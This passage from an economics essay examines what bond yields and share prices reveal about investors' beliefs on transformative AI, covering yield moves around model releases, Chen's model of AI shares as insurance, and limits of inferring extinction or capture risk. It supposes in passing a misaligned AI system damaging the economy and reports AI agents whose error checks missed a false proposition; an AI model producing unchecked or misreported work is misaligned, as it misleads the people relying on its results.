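In Maresca's earlier model, a race for shares of AI labour raised interest rates before AI arrived. Maresca has since built a model in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20. For a safe bond, g is the growth that the bond's buyers expect in their own consumption. If savers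 expected their consumption to shrink by 2 percent a year, the rule with σ at 1 would give a rate of −1 percent. The rate can stay that low only if the owners of AI don't borrow enough from savers to push it back up. They might not, since fixed debt is dangerous for someone whose fortune depends on a single technology. This possibility is probably the most serious weakness in the original argument, since in most models of full automation the gains go to owners.

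Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes another objection, from Nicholas Decker, that if goods improve a great deal, a dollar may bring more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then save more and rates would fall. This effect would have to be very large to offset the effect of a boom on rates. With growth of 30 percent and σ at 1, better goods alone would have to raise the value of a unit of consumption by 28 percent a year to keep the interest rate at 3 percent. Official statistics already count some improvements in quality as extra consumption, so the objection depends on the improvements they miss.

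Disasters that people survive are harder to dismiss, because fear of them pushes rates down, as in Barro's model. A yearly chance h of losing a fraction b of consumption lowers the interest rate by

h·((1 − b)^(−σ) − 1).

A 1 percent yearly chance of losing half of consumption lowers the interest rate by one percentage point at σ = 1 and by three at σ = 2. At σ = 1, this exactly offsets the effect of a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, so the interest rate would be the same whether investors feared both risks or neither.

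The last difficulty is that investors can't collect on a bet after extinction. An investor who foresees extinction can gain only by spending money sooner, and most people can't borrow much to do that. Chow and colleagues suggest betting that real rates will rise, and estimate that a correct bet could earn $1 trillion in the American government bond market alone. If the 10-year yield rose from 2.78 to 5 percent, a bond with a single payment due in ten years would lose about 20 percent of its price, and someone who had bet against it would collect the difference. But that bet pays only if other investors change their minds while everyone is still alive. An investor can therefore profit from foreseeing a gradual boom or a spreading fear, but not a sudden catastrophe, so few traders have a reason to correct prices that ignore that risk.

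### How yields moved when new AI models came out

Interest rates depend on many things besides expectations about AI, so a cleaner test is how yields change when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, measured this around 15 release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields on long-term American government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points between 15 trading days before a release and 15 after it.

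The rule predicts the reverse if new models make investors expect faster growth or greater danger. The result is also hard to reconcile with the view that bond investors ignore AI.

The current version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. More than half are in 2025, so the periods around them overlap, and the paper uses a regression to separate their effects. Bond yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers often see models early. The average fall exceeds 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasts about six weeks.

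To test whether the movements could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and checked how often these gave equally large movements. For 10-year bonds and a window of 15 days on each side, fewer than 1 set in 100 did. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of movements this large arising by chance is about 4 percent for that window and 13 percent for a window of 30 days. Leaving out any single release makes little difference, which matters because two of the models came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

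Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using forecasts from Metaculus. Around 17 of the releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer, and around the other 13 it moved further away. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. That makes a coincidence less likely, although yields didn't rise when the forecasts moved further away. They suspect that even those releases brought mildly good news. Another Metaculus forecast, the chance of human-level AI before 2040, rose slightly on average around those 13 too.

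Taken at face value, the results imply that, in a standard model with σ at 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. These numbers become implausible when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have dropped by about 1.5 points, which is most of America's usual 2 percent. Alternatively, investors in 2022 would have had to believe that the chance of an extreme outcome was at least 2.9 percent a year. That belief would have added 2.9 points to the 10-year yield, which was only 1.6 percent. Yields also ended the period higher than they began, so either the falls faded or other news outweighed them.

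A further test suggests that extreme outcomes are not the whole explanation. If humanity died out or money stopped mattering, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that pay on the same day would both become worthless, so the ratio of their prices doesn't depend on the chance of either outcome. Yet for bonds of nine years or longer, the ratio changed around the time of the releases.

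Several other readings fit falling yields without gloom about growth:

- Savers expect AI to enrich other people, as in Maresca's newer model.
- The gains go to wealthy households, which save a large part of them and buy safe bonds.
- Faster growth makes the American government more likely to pay its debts in full.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth would raise the value of American government debt, because tax revenue rises slightly faster than the economy while much of the government's spending hardly responds. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the AI model releases. It should have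 fallen if investors had come to think the debt safer.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some evidence for the readings about inequality. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it finds that yields fall around releases of closed models, which only their makers control, and rise around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. That is what one would expect if investors thought closed models would leave more of the gains with a few owners. But the sample is small, and the labs that release open models differ from other labs in many ways.

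### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates to beliefs about growth, though they are a more obvious place to look for beliefs about AI. Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. Suppose the dividends of a broad share index grow as fast as the economy, with ρ at 1 percent. If σ is 1, the index is worth 100 times its dividends at any growth rate. If σ is 2, it is worth 33 times its dividends at 2 percent growth and about 3 times at 30 percent. Chow and colleagues conclude that the direction of faster growth's effect on share prices is uncertain. Around the model releases, neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved in a clear direction.

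Shares in AI companies are still expensive. The Nasdaq index, which includes many of them, has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and Chen notes that the S&P 500 is at a historically high multiple of its dividends. The simplest explanation is that investors expect large profits. Another, from Chen's model, is that people buy AI shares as a hedge against harm from AI.

In the model, a singularity, Chen's word for a sudden but finite jump in output, has a small probability of occurring each year. When it occurs, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. The rest of consumption goes to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household can't buy. Dividends from public AI companies grow from 15 to 32 percent of the total and become 3.2 times as large, while other companies'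 dividends grow by only 20 percent.

The household's γ is 4, so after losing a quarter of its consumption it values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before. AI shares pay the most when the household most needs the money. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
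|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 percent | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1 percent | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 23.2 | 12.6 |
| 1 percent | 20 percent | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1 percent yearly chance, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap because investors would not be alive to benefit from the shares as insurance.

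Most of the doubling in the model comes from the shares' value as insurance against a fall in the household's consumption in a singularity, rather than from faster dividend growth. If consumption stayed level, the same equations would give multiples of 11.8 and 9.7, a gap of only 22 percent. The premium doesn't depend much on the high γ, since at γ = 2 the multiples are about 36 and 20.

Other shares also become more expensive as the risk of a singularity grows, from 9.5 times dividends with no risk to 13.3 times with a 1 percent risk, much as disaster risk raised share prices in Barro's model.

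AI agents produced the paper's model, proofs and text, while Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, the tests and a preface. Solving the pricing equation again confirms the main price results of 26.5 and 13.3. But Chen reports that Proposition 3, which says that households who can't insure themselves may want to block AI even when its total benefits exceed its costs, is wrong as stated and holds only if extinction is left out. The agents that were meant to catch such errors missed it. That part of the paper also sets the utility of extinction at zero but leaves out the constant ū, so extinction counts as an improvement.

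The model is only suggestive evidence about real share prices. A price premium of the same size would appear if investors expected AI profits to grow fast, and the model's prediction that bad news for workers should lift AI shares is hard to test. Nvidia's shares did not respond to faster progress, which is mild evidence against it, but a single company's share price is so volatile that a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

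### Which interruptions prices can reveal

In the formula D/(r + h − g), a point of hazard cancels a point of growth, so very different companies can have the same price. With a discount rate of 8 percent, a company whose income grows by 3 percent with no hazard is worth 20 times its income, and so is one that grows by 13 percent with a 10 percent yearly chance of collapse. An investor can't tell the two companies apart from the share price alone.

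An AI company's bonds can help to separate its expected growth from its risk of failure, because a bond pays a fixed amount however fast the company grows. If investors expect to recover nothing after a failure, a bond that yields two percentage points more than a government bond implies at most about a 2 percent chance of failure each year. The actual chance is probably lower, because investors also want compensation for bearing the risk. This method works for halts, accidents and seizures that ruin one company while the courts and the rest of the market survive. It works less well for a large company with other businesses, which can still pay its debts if its AI fails.

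A halt or a misaligned system that damaged the whole economy without ending it should lower the yields on safe government bonds and raise the yields on risky companies' bonds. Investors' fear of such an event might therefore show up in bond yields, but fear of an ordinary recession would affect them in much the same way.

Prices are even harder to interpret as evidence of capture, in which a few owners take most of the gains from AI. If those owners keep honouring public shares, AI shares become more valuable and safe bonds may too, as in Chen's and Maresca's models. Prices would be the same if investors welcomed AI profits and saved most of them. If investors also fear that the owners might stop honouring the shares, AI shares should fall, and the two fears would offset each other.

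Extinction risk is harder to infer from prices than the risk of any other interruption. No asset pays out after extinction, and the prospect of extinction raises interest rates, as does the prospect of a boom, while the prospect of a disaster that people survive lowers them. The extinction hazards that matter most are also too small to detect in interest rates. With γ at 2, the planner in Jones's model should refuse a permanent extinction hazard above about 0.1 percent a year, but a hazard of that size would add only 0.1 percentage points to interest rates. The American 10-year real yield rose by six times as much between June and October 2026.
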